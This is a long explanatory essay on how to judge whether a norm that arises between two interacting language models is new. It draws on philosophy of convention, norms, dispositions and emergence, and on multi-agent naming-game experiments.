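# When a norm that emerges between two AI models counts as new

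## Norms, conventions and the four ways a meeting of two models can end

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect one another to follow it, such as queuing at a counter or returning a favour. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, increasingly work together on tasks, and two that interact repeatedly sometimes settle on a rule too. If they were trained differently, the rule may be one that neither seemed to follow before. It is still hard to establish that the rule is new, because one model may already have been inclined to follow it, or both may have learned it from the human writing they were trained on.

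In an invented example, two models, A and B, share a computing budget of ten hours a day, and each has a task to run. When managing the budget alone, A splits the hours equally, while B gives all ten to the more urgent task. When they manage it together, they disagree for some days and then agree that whichever model yields today has first claim tomorrow. The example is not evidence, but it is simple enough to test definitions on.

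### What changes when two models talk

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it has as input at that point, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that software has added.

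Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the same form, whether it is a recipe or a quarrel. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that a person or another model has rated highly. Two assistants can differ because of either stage.

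While two deployed models talk, their weights ordinarily stay frozen. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, write such a conversation as a series of random draws. In a simplified notation, the message $m_t$ that model A writes in turn $t$ is

$$m_t \sim P_A(\text{message} \mid \text{task}, \text{role}, H_t)$$

Here $P_A$ is the probabilities that A's weights produce, the role is the part A's instructions assign to it, and $H_t$ is the dialogue up to that point. B's reply is drawn the same way from B's own probabilities, with A's latest message added to the dialogue. $P_A$ has no subscript $t$ because the function is the same in every turn, and only $H_t$ grows. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which artificial agents adapt to experience: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and in-context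 learning. Only in-context learning is possible with frozen weights, because it changes behaviour through the text in the context alone.

It follows that A and B were, in one sense, always disposed to follow the yielding rule, given a conversation like the one they had. Anyone who claims the rule is new therefore has to say what they are comparing it with. It also follows that the rule lasts only as long as the models can see the text that carries it. To save memory, Anantaprayoon and colleagues let each model see only the two most recent turns of the dialogue. In a setup like that, a rule the models agreed on in turn one and never restated would be gone by turn four.

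### Conventions and norms

Philosophers usually start from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), whose account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis began with coordination problems. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or to Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, and neither cares which restaurant it is. Suppose they face this choice every week and always end up at Luigi's. On Lewis's definition, the regularity is a convention if the following holds and is common knowledge between them (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on):

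- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all but one at least conform;
- everyone would have preferred conformity to some alternative, such as Fabio's, had the others conformed to that.

The clause about an alternative captures what is arbitrary in a convention. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work as well. Everybody eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because they have no such alternative. A convention also doesn't need an explicit agreement. People could hardly have agreed explicitly on the first words of a language, because they would have needed a language to do so.

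Nothing in Lewis's list makes it wrong to break a convention. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that he had left out the sense that one ought to conform. Lewis had anticipated this, and argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and will be reproached. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without treating it as a norm. Two language models, for example, could use the same name for a file for weeks, and neither might react if the other changed it.

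Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), supplies what Lewis's lacks. By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and think they ought to (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation has force only if sanctions may follow. In a pair of models, "enough others" means the one partner.

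Bicchieri also says that conventions and social norms solve different problems. A convention settles a coordination problem, so nobody gives anything up by following it, while a social norm applies where interests partly conflict. In her version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and expects the other to follow it, ranks joint cooperation first and joint defection second. The norm thus turns the conflict into a coordination game, in which the best thing to do is whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise describes norms as equilibria that self-fulfilling expectations hold in place. If the other player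 defects despite this expectation, Bicchieri's norm follower may go back to playing the original game.

The same yielding rule could be a convention or a norm in Bicchieri's sense, depending on the payoffs. Bicchieri mentions that two people who prefer different outings might settle on alternating, and that this would be a convention. A and B are in the same position if both jobs crash whenever both claim the machine. But if a model can gain by taking the hours two days running, it has to give something up to follow the rule, and only a norm in Bicchieri's sense would hold it to that.

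### What would show that a pair has a norm

A joint norm is a rule that both models in a pair follow, expect each other to follow, and consider it a fault to break. This doesn't require conscious beliefs. Bicchieri understands beliefs and preferences as dispositions to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, which people may notice in themselves only when something goes wrong. "A expects B to yield" therefore describes how A will act and answer under given conditions, which an experimenter can vary.

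The definition excludes several things that look like norms in a transcript. One is a mere regularity, such as people in Pittsburgh wearing coats in winter, which they would do even if everyone else stopped. Two models that thank each other at the end of every message may likewise be acting independently, each because of its own training. The definition also excludes shared verbal habits. If A starts to call the budget "the pot" and B copies the word, they have at most a convention, unless one of them objects when the other says "budget". *Convention for One Thought* argues that single individuals often develop conventions too, to coordinate with their own past and future selves.

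A one-off agreement is also not a norm, because a norm is a rule for a type of situation. Anantaprayoon and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposing roles and a dilemma, such as which of two critical patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. After each turn, another model judged whether the two had reached a concrete plan, and if so the negotiation ended. This is a reasonable way to detect a deal, but it doesn't show how the same two copies would allocate the next ventilator.

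To show that A and B follow the yielding rule, an experimenter would need to observe their choices over many days, including days on which following it is much worse for one of them. Testing whether the rule is conditional on the partner requires an intervention. The experimenter can stop a run on day ten, replace B's last messages with ones in which B ignores the rule, and restart A from there. If A keeps yielding indefinitely, it has a habit rather than a conditional rule. This test is far easier with models than with people, because the experimenter can restart the same model from the same day ten as many times as needed.

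Expectations are harder to observe, so Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked agents to report theirs. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played twenty rounds of a game in which each held 10 units and could contribute any part to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each unit returned only 0.4 to the agent that contributed it, although the group did best if everyone contributed everything. After each round, every agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was socially acceptable. These reports partly predicted what the agents did next. An agent's next contribution rose by about 0.21 units for each unit its last one fell short of what it called acceptable, and by about 0.17 for each unit it fell short of what it called typical. Part of this may be a statistical artifact, because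 an unusually low contribution widens the gap and also makes a rise in the next round likely. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, the reports of what was acceptable predicted almost nothing.

Asking the questions also changed the agents' behaviour. The agents saw their own earlier reports when they made their next choice, and adding the questions raised average contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 units. An experimenter who asks A every evening what B ought to do tomorrow may therefore help create the norm the question was meant to detect, so some runs need to omit the questions.

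The remaining test is whether the models treat a breach as a fault. If B takes the hours out of turn, A might only revise its forecast of what B will do, or it might object and demand the hours back, and B might make amends. Objections alone are weak evidence. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that current models lack the idea that a decision to sanction depends on what others do and expect, and that they do not separate empirical from normative expectations about enforcement. A model with this weakness might object to any conduct that resembles a violation, so the experimenter should also have B break a rule that the pair never adopted and see whether A complains just as much. The last day of a run whose length both models know is also informative, because a model that owes a turn then gains nothing by giving it up, just as the traveller in Bicchieri's example gains nothing by tipping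 at a diner they will never visit again.

### Contagion, compromise, stalemate, novel norm

Repeated meetings between two models with different rules can end in broadly four ways. Under contagion, one model adopts the other's rule, so that A and B both split equally or both go by urgency. Under compromise, they settle between their two positions. If A would give the most urgent task five hours and B would give it ten, they agree on seven or eight. In a stalemate, no shared rule forms, and they argue again every morning. A novel norm is a shared rule that belonged to neither model and does not lie between their original rules. The yielding rule appears to qualify because it depends on who gave way yesterday, and neither an equal split nor a ranking by urgency depends on that.

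Placing a run in one of these categories requires knowing what each model does without the other. In the solo condition, a model does the task under the same instructions but with no partner. In self-play, two copies of the same model interact. In a mixed pair, two different models interact.

Experiments have found something like contagion between models, though for beliefs rather than rules. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) tracked beliefs about the next day's temperature and commuting time through populations of agents, and found that a consensus, once established, sustained itself. A Mistral model tended to give more weight to its own prior view, relative to social pressure, than a Qwen model did. If the same is true of rules, which model gives way in a mixed pair may depend more on how much weight each gives its prior view than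 on the merits of either rule. Values can also pass between models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), different models debated who was to blame in moral dilemmas, and the values they invoked were more alike in rounds where they agreed on the verdict. Some of that is probably selection, since models that already share values will agree more often, but the study also traced values that one model adopted from the other in debates that began with disagreement.

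Huang and colleagues produced something close to a stalemate. They prompted three agents to represent an East Asian, a South Asian religious and a modern Western community, and had them plan a festival together over ten rounds. The agents made conflicting demands. One wanted a large performance at midday, when another wanted absolute silence, and one wanted shoes off in sacred areas where another insisted on footwear for safety. A fourth model, the Summary Agent, listed the conflicts after each round and scored from 0 to 10 how close the three were to a joint plan, with 8 as the threshold for success. In three runs without mediation, one occasionally passed 8 in the later rounds and the other two stayed near 5, which meant a fragile plan with serious friction remaining. In one run, the agent that wanted the performance offered to move it from twelve o'clock to eleven, but the agent that wanted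 silence called midday silence a "spiritual necessity" and the offer did not settle the conflict.

The researchers then changed only the Summary Agent's instructions, so that it also proposed compromises. Agreement scores in all three runs rose quickly by the second or third round and settled between 9 and 10. The difference is large, but three runs per condition are very few, and the Summary Agent was now scoring agreement on its own proposals. The experiment also differs from the case of A and B, because the clashing norms came from prompts rather than different training, and a plan for one festival is a one-off agreement.

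It does show how easily one could credit a pair with a rule that came from somewhere else. One option that Huang and colleagues describe for the Summary Agent was to replace the demand for shoes with specially engineered flooring that would be equally safe. Such a rule belongs to neither side and is not halfway between them, so by its content alone it would pass for a novel norm, even though it would have come from the mediator. Similarly, suppose a scheduling program had suggested to A and B that whoever yields today should have first claim tomorrow. They might have followed the rule faithfully and protested at every breach. It would then be a joint norm, but the two of them would not have produced it.

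## New compared with what

Suppose no scheduling program interfered, and A and B arrived at the yielding rule by themselves. One could still argue that the rule was not new, because neither model's weights changed while they talked. That argument would apply to every pair of frozen models, so if it were sound, no experiment on such models could find a new norm.

### The argument from fixed functions

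The first premise is that a frozen model is a fixed function. *Prεεmpt* (2025), a paper on protecting sensitive details in prompts, defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm and treats random token sampling as a separate step. The weights therefore fix A's probabilities for every possible context before A and B interact.

The second premise is that the probability of a whole text is a product. *Multichannel Generative Language Model* (2020) writes the probability of several sequences this way, with each sequence conditional on the earlier ones and each token conditional on everything before it. A dialogue has the same form, except that two models supply the factors. If A writes the odd-numbered messages and B the even-numbered ones, then

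$$P(m_1,\dots,m_T) \;=\; \prod_{t\ \text{odd}} P_A(m_t \mid c_A, H_t)\;\times \prod_{t\ \text{even}} P_B(m_t \mid c_B, H_t)$$

As before, $m_t$ is a message and $H_t$ is the dialogue before it. The symbols $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the task and role in each model's own instructions. Every factor belongs to either A or B, and there is none for the pair.

The third premise follows from the formula. The conversation took place, so its probability and every factor in the product were above zero. Each model could therefore already produce every line it contributed, given the lines before it. Each could even have written the other's lines, because the softmax, the last step of the usual computation, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. (Some software discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, but that is a setting, not a property of the weights.) On this argument, the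 norm was already there.

The three premises are sound, but the same reasoning would show that A already held every rule that can be written down, including the opposite of the yielding rule. If every token has some probability, so does every text. Even an untrained model that gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would count as holding the yielding rule, although it would write a given 20-token statement of that rule only once in $10^{100}$ attempts on average.

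John Locke, in *No Innate Principles in the Mind*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), made the same complaint about innate ideas. He argued that if a capacity to know something is enough to make it innate, then every truth a person comes to know is innate. Leibniz replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) recounts, that the mind is like a block of marble whose veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor could cut any shape from the block, but the veins favour that one. A language model's probabilities are like the veins. Whether A's weights made the yielding rule likely, and under what circumstances, is a more informative question than whether A could write the rule, which is trivially true.

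### Held with what probability, and in which contexts

"Held" therefore needs a probability threshold, $\theta$, and a stated class of contexts, $C$. A model $M$ holds a rule $R$, relative to these two, if at least one context $c$ in the class makes it likely enough that $M$ will follow the rule:

$$\max_{c \in C} P_M(R \mid c) \;\ge\; \theta$$

The probability $P_M(R \mid c)$ covers all the continuations in which $M$ follows the rule, whatever their wording. It has to cover them all because any particular transcript of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable, even one in which A does exactly what it always does. An experimenter can estimate the probability by running $M$ many times from the same context and taking the fraction of runs in which it follows the rule. To reach $\theta = 0.2$, $M$ would have to follow the rule in about 20 runs out of 100.

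The choice of 0.2 is arbitrary, but $\theta$ should at least exceed the rate at which the behaviour occurs by chance. For example, if a coin toss decided who went first each morning, the two models would alternate for three days in a quarter of runs.

The class of contexts, $C$, matters more than the threshold. If $C$ contains only the default instructions, the definition covers only what a model does by default. Widening $C$ extends the definition to latent dispositions, and can only add to the rules that a model counts as holding. The claim that neither model held the rule is therefore stronger when $C$ is wider, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies $C$.

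The debate about innate traits had a similar problem. In *Innateness*, Gross and Rey discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's proposal that a trait is innate for a genotype if it emerges in all of a range of environments. With no limit on the range, practically no trait would be innate, because extreme deprivation prevents almost any of them. (The definition of "held" has the opposite problem. It requires only one suitable context, so with no limit on the class of contexts, every model holds every rule.) Limiting the range to typical environments doesn't work either, because most spiders die before adulthood, so some traits that seem innate emerge in very few environments. Sober suggested that the right range may depend on what one is trying to explain, as it does when people call something a poison. The same seems true of models. An engineer predicting A's behavior next week needs to consider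 only the instructions A is likely to get, while someone asking where the yielding rule came from needs to consider a much wider class.

Gross and Rey also describe the opposite mistake, which is to assume that something wasn't learned because it appears in every normal environment. In any normal environment, a person would come to believe that she has a nose, but she presumably learned it. Similarly, A might yield in every context an experimenter tries only because they all include the same sentence about being fair to colleagues.

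### A partner's messages as prompts

A defender of the fixed-function argument could still reply that B was only a roundabout way of finding prompts that bring out what was already in A. A's input is text, and its probabilities do not depend on who wrote that text. If a person had typed everything B wrote, A would have answered with the same probabilities.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) supports part of this. One model that switches between several agents' instructions produces the same distribution over transcripts as separate agents do, given the same visible context and sampling settings. This result holds only when all the agents run on one underlying model, so it applies to self-play but doesn't show that one model could replace both A and B. But the objection requires only that someone could paste B's messages into A's context.

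But a prompt can contain the rule. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to search for prompts that would make a fixed target model produce a chosen output. In some training runs, the models learned mainly to write "repeat after me", followed by the output. The researchers considered this strategy valid but uninteresting, and penalised prompts like those already found so that later rounds would discover others. If B had proposed the yielding rule and A had agreed, typing B's proposal into a fresh copy of A would be just as uninteresting, because it would show only that A accepts a reasonable suggestion.

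This worry appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates questions an uneducated slave until the slave works out a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Socrates concludes that the slave had the knowledge all along. Sceptics have replied that Socrates supplied the answers through his questions. The class $C$ has to exclude contexts that state or presuppose the rule, which would supply it in the same way.

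This exclusion answers only part of the objection. In most runs, one model is the first to state the rule, and nothing in its context states it yet. Suppose B complains on day six that it has given way three times and got nothing in return, and A then proposes the yielding rule. The experimenter restarts A from that complaint 100 times, and A proposes the rule 60 times. The complaint states no rule and a person could have typed it, so A had a latent disposition to propose the rule, and the objection is right.

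If A proposes the rule in only one restart out of 100, the objection fails, because A had no such tendency and the pair got its rule by a rare accident. The objection is also much weaker if the models build the rule in pieces. For example, A might suggest keeping a tally of who gave way, B that the tally should settle disputes, and A that it should reset each day. By the last step, the context already contains most of the rule, and neither model wrote all of it.

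"Presuppose" is hard to pin down, as a few possible prompts for A show:

- "Whose turn is it to go first?" does not state the yielding rule, but it takes for granted that there are turns.
- A log of six days on which the two models happened to alternate contains no rule at all, yet a model that has learned to continue patterns will probably alternate on the seventh. In an example from Li and colleagues, the words "The quick brown fox jumps" bring out "over the lazy dog", although that phrase appears nowhere in the prompt.
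- "Be fair over the long run" expresses a value that the yielding rule serves, but so do dozens of other rules.
- "B gave way yesterday" is a bare fact. Excluding it would make the test impossible, because a rule about yesterday cannot show itself in a context that has no yesterday.

One way to judge such cases is to show the prompt to people who have not seen the run and ask them to guess the rule. If they guess correctly much more often than people who saw only the task description, the prompt reveals the rule. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, so it would be better to report results under both a strict and a generous classification.

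The class should also exclude nonsense. Li and colleagues rewarded fluent prompts because unrestricted searches often produce gibberish strings. If such a string made A yield, we would learn little about how A behaves with any partner it is likely to meet.

### Four grades of novelty

With these terms, a claim that a norm is new can have any of four strengths.

1. **Grade one: not shown by default.** Neither model follows the rule in the solo condition, under its ordinary instructions.
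2. **Grade two: not elicited.** Neither model, tested without the other, follows the rule with probability $\theta$ or more in any context in the stated class, which excludes contexts that state or presuppose the rule.
3. **Grade three: not predicted.** Over many runs, the pair arrives at the rule much more often than measurements of the two models taken separately would predict.
4. **Grade four: out of reach.** Neither model can produce the rule at all, in any context.

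The fixed-function argument works well against grade four. If neither model could write the lines that make up a rule, the product of their probabilities would be zero, so the pair could not write them either. The argument does not count against the other three grades, and it seems convincing mainly because "there already" can mean any of the four.

The grades run roughly from weak to strong, but a rule can reach grade three without reaching grade two. For example, A may reliably propose the yielding rule after a certain kind of complaint. If the class includes that complaint, the rule fails grade two. But tests of B alone may not have shown that B would complain, so the rule can still reach grade three. An experimenter should therefore test the two grades separately.

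Grade three refers to many runs because chance alone can make a single outcome unpredictable. If "pot" and "fund" are equally good names for the budget, the pair may pick either by chance. No measurement will predict which, but that doesn't make the choice a discovery.

The grades also apply to what each model does, such as A yielding when B yielded the day before. They do not apply to the overall pattern of turn-taking, which no model could show alone. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, objects on similar grounds to definitions of emergence based on properties of wholes and parts, because they make a great many ordinary properties emergent.

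The yielding rule reaches grade one because the example stipulates that neither model follows it alone. It would probably fail grade two if the class of contexts is broad. People often settle disputes by taking turns, and a model that reads that a colleague gave way yesterday may well offer to give way today. Whether a rule can count as new when similar rules are common in the training text is a separate dispute. An arbitrary rule, such as giving first claim to whichever model wrote the shorter message last night, would have a better chance of reaching grade two. Whether the yielding rule reaches grade three is unknown until someone measures both models and makes a prediction, and grade four is impossible.

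### Clocks, compounds and simulations

Grade three resembles an older idea in philosophy. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, called the behaviour of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts' proportions and arrangement and of how they behave "taken separately or in other combinations". A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense, because someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Broad thought silver chloride a more plausible case because, as far as anyone then knew, chemists could learn its properties only by studying samples of it.

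Broad pointed out that explaining any whole requires knowing how the parts behave separately and also, independently, how their behaviours combine. Two taps that each deliver a known amount of water may deliver less than the sum when both are open, if they share a pipe. For two frozen models, we know exactly how the behaviours combine, because software adds each message to the other model's context and the product formula gives the result. A and B are thus more like a clock than like silver chloride, provided that A's "separate" behaviour includes its response to anything B might write. Nobody can measure all of that. Broad also described forming silver chloride with chlorine as a property of silver that nobody knows until the two meet. A's response to B's complaint is likewise a property of A that may go unmeasured until B complains.

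In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed a milder notion. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from external conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to tell whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino would grow forever was to run the game and watch. He counts chance effects as external conditions, so the definition can cover random draws of tokens. Given both models' weights and every draw, a computer could replay the ten days in which A and B arrived at their rule. There is probably no much shorter way to derive the rule, though nobody has proved this for language models.

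The norm is then probably weakly emergent, but this does little to set it apart. Bedau thinks that weak emergence is rampant in all complex systems, and A's habit of splitting hours equally when alone may also take a simulation to discover. The notion is still useful here because it shows that people may have to run a system to find out what a rule is, even when the parts completely determine that rule.

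*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that critics have objected that weak emergence is really about the limits of what people can know. Bedau replies that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system. Grade three avoids this dispute because it is explicitly a claim about what certain measurements predict. Those measurements could even be used as inputs to a simulation of the two models.

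### New to the pair, new in history

Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes two senses in which an idea can be new. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the psychological sense, even though Shakespeare wrote it first. Boden would not count the comparison as creative if an adult had been encouraging her to speak figuratively and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. The same reasoning supports excluding prompts that give a rule away.

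The yielding rule is certainly not new in history, since people have taken turns for a very long time. That doesn't refute a claim about what A and B held at the start, which is closer to Boden's psychological sense. The comparison is imperfect, however, because one can be fairly sure that a particular child has not read *Macbeth*, but it is harder to be sure what a language model has not encountered when it has processed more text than anyone can read.

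Boden also distinguishes exploring a style of thought from transforming it. Exploring is like taking a small road that the driver had never noticed but that was already on the map. Transforming the style changes the map, making possible an idea that the old style ruled out. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), quoted in *The paradox resolved?*, she adds that anyone who calls an idea creative must identify the generative principles that made it impossible. If the principles are A's weights, frozen models can only explore, which is the fixed-function argument again. If they are the habits A shows under its default instructions, a conversation can take A well outside them. Boden's requirement is therefore much like the requirement to state the class of contexts.

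### Tendencies that belong to the pair

A and B together may have had a tendency towards the yielding rule that neither had alone. Whether that makes sense depends on what dispositions are. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. David Lewis rejects this account in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) because the test itself can create or destroy the disposition. An object that is not fragile might become fragile at the moment someone strikes it, and so break.

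When a model follows a rule that a leading prompt has put into its context, this is poor evidence that the model was disposed to follow the rule before. The prompt seems to have created the disposition, but saying so requires treating the context as part of the model. If "model A" means the weights alone, its dispositions never change. If it means the weights together with ten days of conversation, it can acquire dispositions, just as a glass joint becomes less fragile when a glass-blower anneals it. In this second sense, A is disposed on day ten to protest if model B takes the hours out of turn, and on day one it was not. A new disposition did come into existence between those days, which is consistent with the fixed-function argument because that argument is about the weights.

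Lewis also describes dispositions that come in pairs. If he and a certain disc came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the system of both is disposed to respond when its parts meet. He thinks that in straightforward cases it does not matter which one says.

Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. A copy of A that never meets B then has the same dispositions as the copy that does. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Seungbae Park responds to Jennifer McKitrick, who argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can have one while a perfect duplicate lacks it. For instance, a key seems to lose its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, though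 the key stays the same. Park defines a disposition as a fact about how an object would interact with another object under a certain condition. On a definition like this, one can say the key lost no disposition, because it would still open the old lock.

On Lewis's and Park's views, A was always disposed to do its part with a partner like B, and B with a partner like A, so it would be wrong to say that neither had any relevant disposition. But the same is true of every rule that a pair of frozen models reaches, so if such dispositions were enough for holding a rule, Locke's complaint would apply again. On McKitrick's view, A may acquire a disposition when B arrives, and "held by neither" could be literally true. This view predicts the same transcripts as Lewis's and Park's, so no experiment will decide between it and theirs.

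Pairing A and B with other models can show how much the yielding rule depends on the particular partner. If A adopts the rule with eight out of ten other models, we can reasonably credit A with the tendency. If A adopts it only with B, and B only with A, the tendency belongs to the pair for practical purposes, because nobody would see it by studying either model with other partners.

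## What each model does alone

To find out whether A or B already had the yielding rule, an experimenter has to test each model alone. The obvious way is to keep the exact wording of the pair's instructions, the memory limit, the sampling settings and the number of turns, and remove only the partner's messages. After a few hundred runs, the experimenter counts those in which the rule appears.

This first-turn test would probably find no sign of the yielding rule, but that would be weak evidence that the rule is new. A model can't follow the rule on its first turn because its context contains no previous day, though it might follow it on its third. Research on naming games, in which agents try to agree on an arbitrary name, shows how misleading first-turn tests can be.

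### No preference at the start

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran groups of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, software picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each copy could see its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a group. With each of four models, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. This is a convention much as Lewis defined it, because any other letter would have served as well.

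If the ten letters were interchangeable, each should have won about a tenth of the runs, but some won far more often. List position could not explain this, because the software shuffled the list for every agent in every round. The researchers therefore tested what agents chose when they had no history. In one case, these first choices were enough to explain the group's result. Given the whole alphabet, Llama-3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and their groups settled on A too. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 also had favourites among the ten letters, which did not include A. A statistical test on thousands of samples detected no favourites in Llama-2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

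A game with only two letters, Q and M, makes the cause easier to trace. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference on the first turn.

| Model | First choices of M, with no history | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2,435 of 5,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,079 of 10,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5,010 of 10,000 | 36 of 40 |

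The result for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The result for Llama-3 is the most informative because it counts against the idea that the group magnified a slight first-turn preference for M, too small to detect. Llama-3 chose M slightly less than half the time, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M.

The bias appeared once agents had histories. Llama-3.1 agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and nearly always switched after a mismatch. On the second turn they showed no significant preference overall and leaned, if anything, towards Q. On the third turn they leaned towards M. After an agent had played M against its partner's Q, and then Q against its partner's M, it chose M with probability 0.848. With the letters swapped throughout, a model that treated them alike would have chosen Q with the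 same probability, but Llama-3.1 chose Q with probability only 0.451.

The 0.848 alone would prove little, because the partner's latest letter in that history was M, so an agent that copied its partner would also choose M. Averaging over the two histories cancels out any effect of copying, and the model still chose M about 70% of the time.

### A collective bias or an overlooked disposition

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They say it can emerge even when agents have no individual bias, and that it is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. But an "isolated" agent here is one with an empty memory. Anyone can type a two-round history into the prompt of a model that has never had a partner and measure the same tendency towards M.

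Later work supports the view that the first-turn test had missed a disposition that models have alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave four models every possible history, one prompt at a time, and recorded the probability of each word. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are only 1,365 histories. Simulations using these probabilities agreed closely with groups of real models, so the group's bias followed from the responses of single agents.

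The group still affected how often each history arose. A model's first-turn preference can even be the opposite of the norm its group settles on. On its own and with no history, Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups of six or more settled more often on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical first-turn tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

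The preference for M reaches grade one of the four grades of novelty. It fails grade two if the class of contexts includes two-round histories and the threshold is below the rate of choosing M that they produce. Each letter appears equally often in these histories, so they do not reveal the answer. I do not expect this verdict to carry over automatically to richer rules, because choosing a letter is much simpler than proposing a way to share a budget.

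The finding also weakens a common safeguard, which is to test a model for existing preferences before it interacts with others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 prompts with no history before running groups of 16 agents on fixed networks. The model chose among ten letters almost uniformly, and they concluded that the later dynamics reflected social and network effects, not existing preferences. This test rules out a strong favourite on the first turn, but not a preference that appears only after two or three mismatches, as Llama-3.1's did.

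### Agreement before any interaction

A solo test can also expose the opposite mistake of crediting interaction with an agreement that was there from the start. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 24 agents, ten names and twelve small open-weight models. Six models formed a convention at interaction 50, the earliest point at which the scoring rule could detect one. Records of the individual choices survived for five of these models. In all five, each of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only a tenth of the time.

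Critics of naming-game studies suggest that models may be reproducing published experiments from their training data. The convergence here could have a simpler explanation, because all the agents had seen the names in the same order and the software recorded the first name in the list whenever it could not read a reply. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still converged on the same name, but now needed between 75 and 129 interactions.

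The study concludes from this that the models shared a preference for the name itself, not for its place in the list. That preference explains which name they settled on. But place in the list, or the rule for unreadable replies, must have contributed to the instant agreement, because shuffling the list slowed it. Either way, if two agents match before seeing each other's choices, neither can have influenced the other. With A and B, an experimenter should compare their first messages before reading the later ones. If both start by suggesting that they take turns, most of the yielding rule was there before they met.

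### Histories, roles and rewordings

A fair solo test therefore has to include histories. These can come from the pair's own runs, which the experimenter can restart just before either model states the rule, as in the example of B's complaint. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did something similar to compare models. They took 240 histories from rounds 100 to 200 of their 1,600-round runs, when most groups had not yet agreed on one letter, and showed them to two other models, which picked the same letter as Gemini in 95% and 94% of cases. Most of those choices depended on the history and hardly at all on the model. If B also proposes the yielding rule when put in A's position, the rule is probably an ordinary response to that kind of dispute rather than something peculiar to A.

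The experimenter should also test each history with the two models' roles swapped. Suppose A claims the hours today on the grounds that it gave way yesterday. In the swapped log, B gave way, so A will let B go first if it follows the rule. If A claims the hours in both versions, it is taking them regardless of who gave way.

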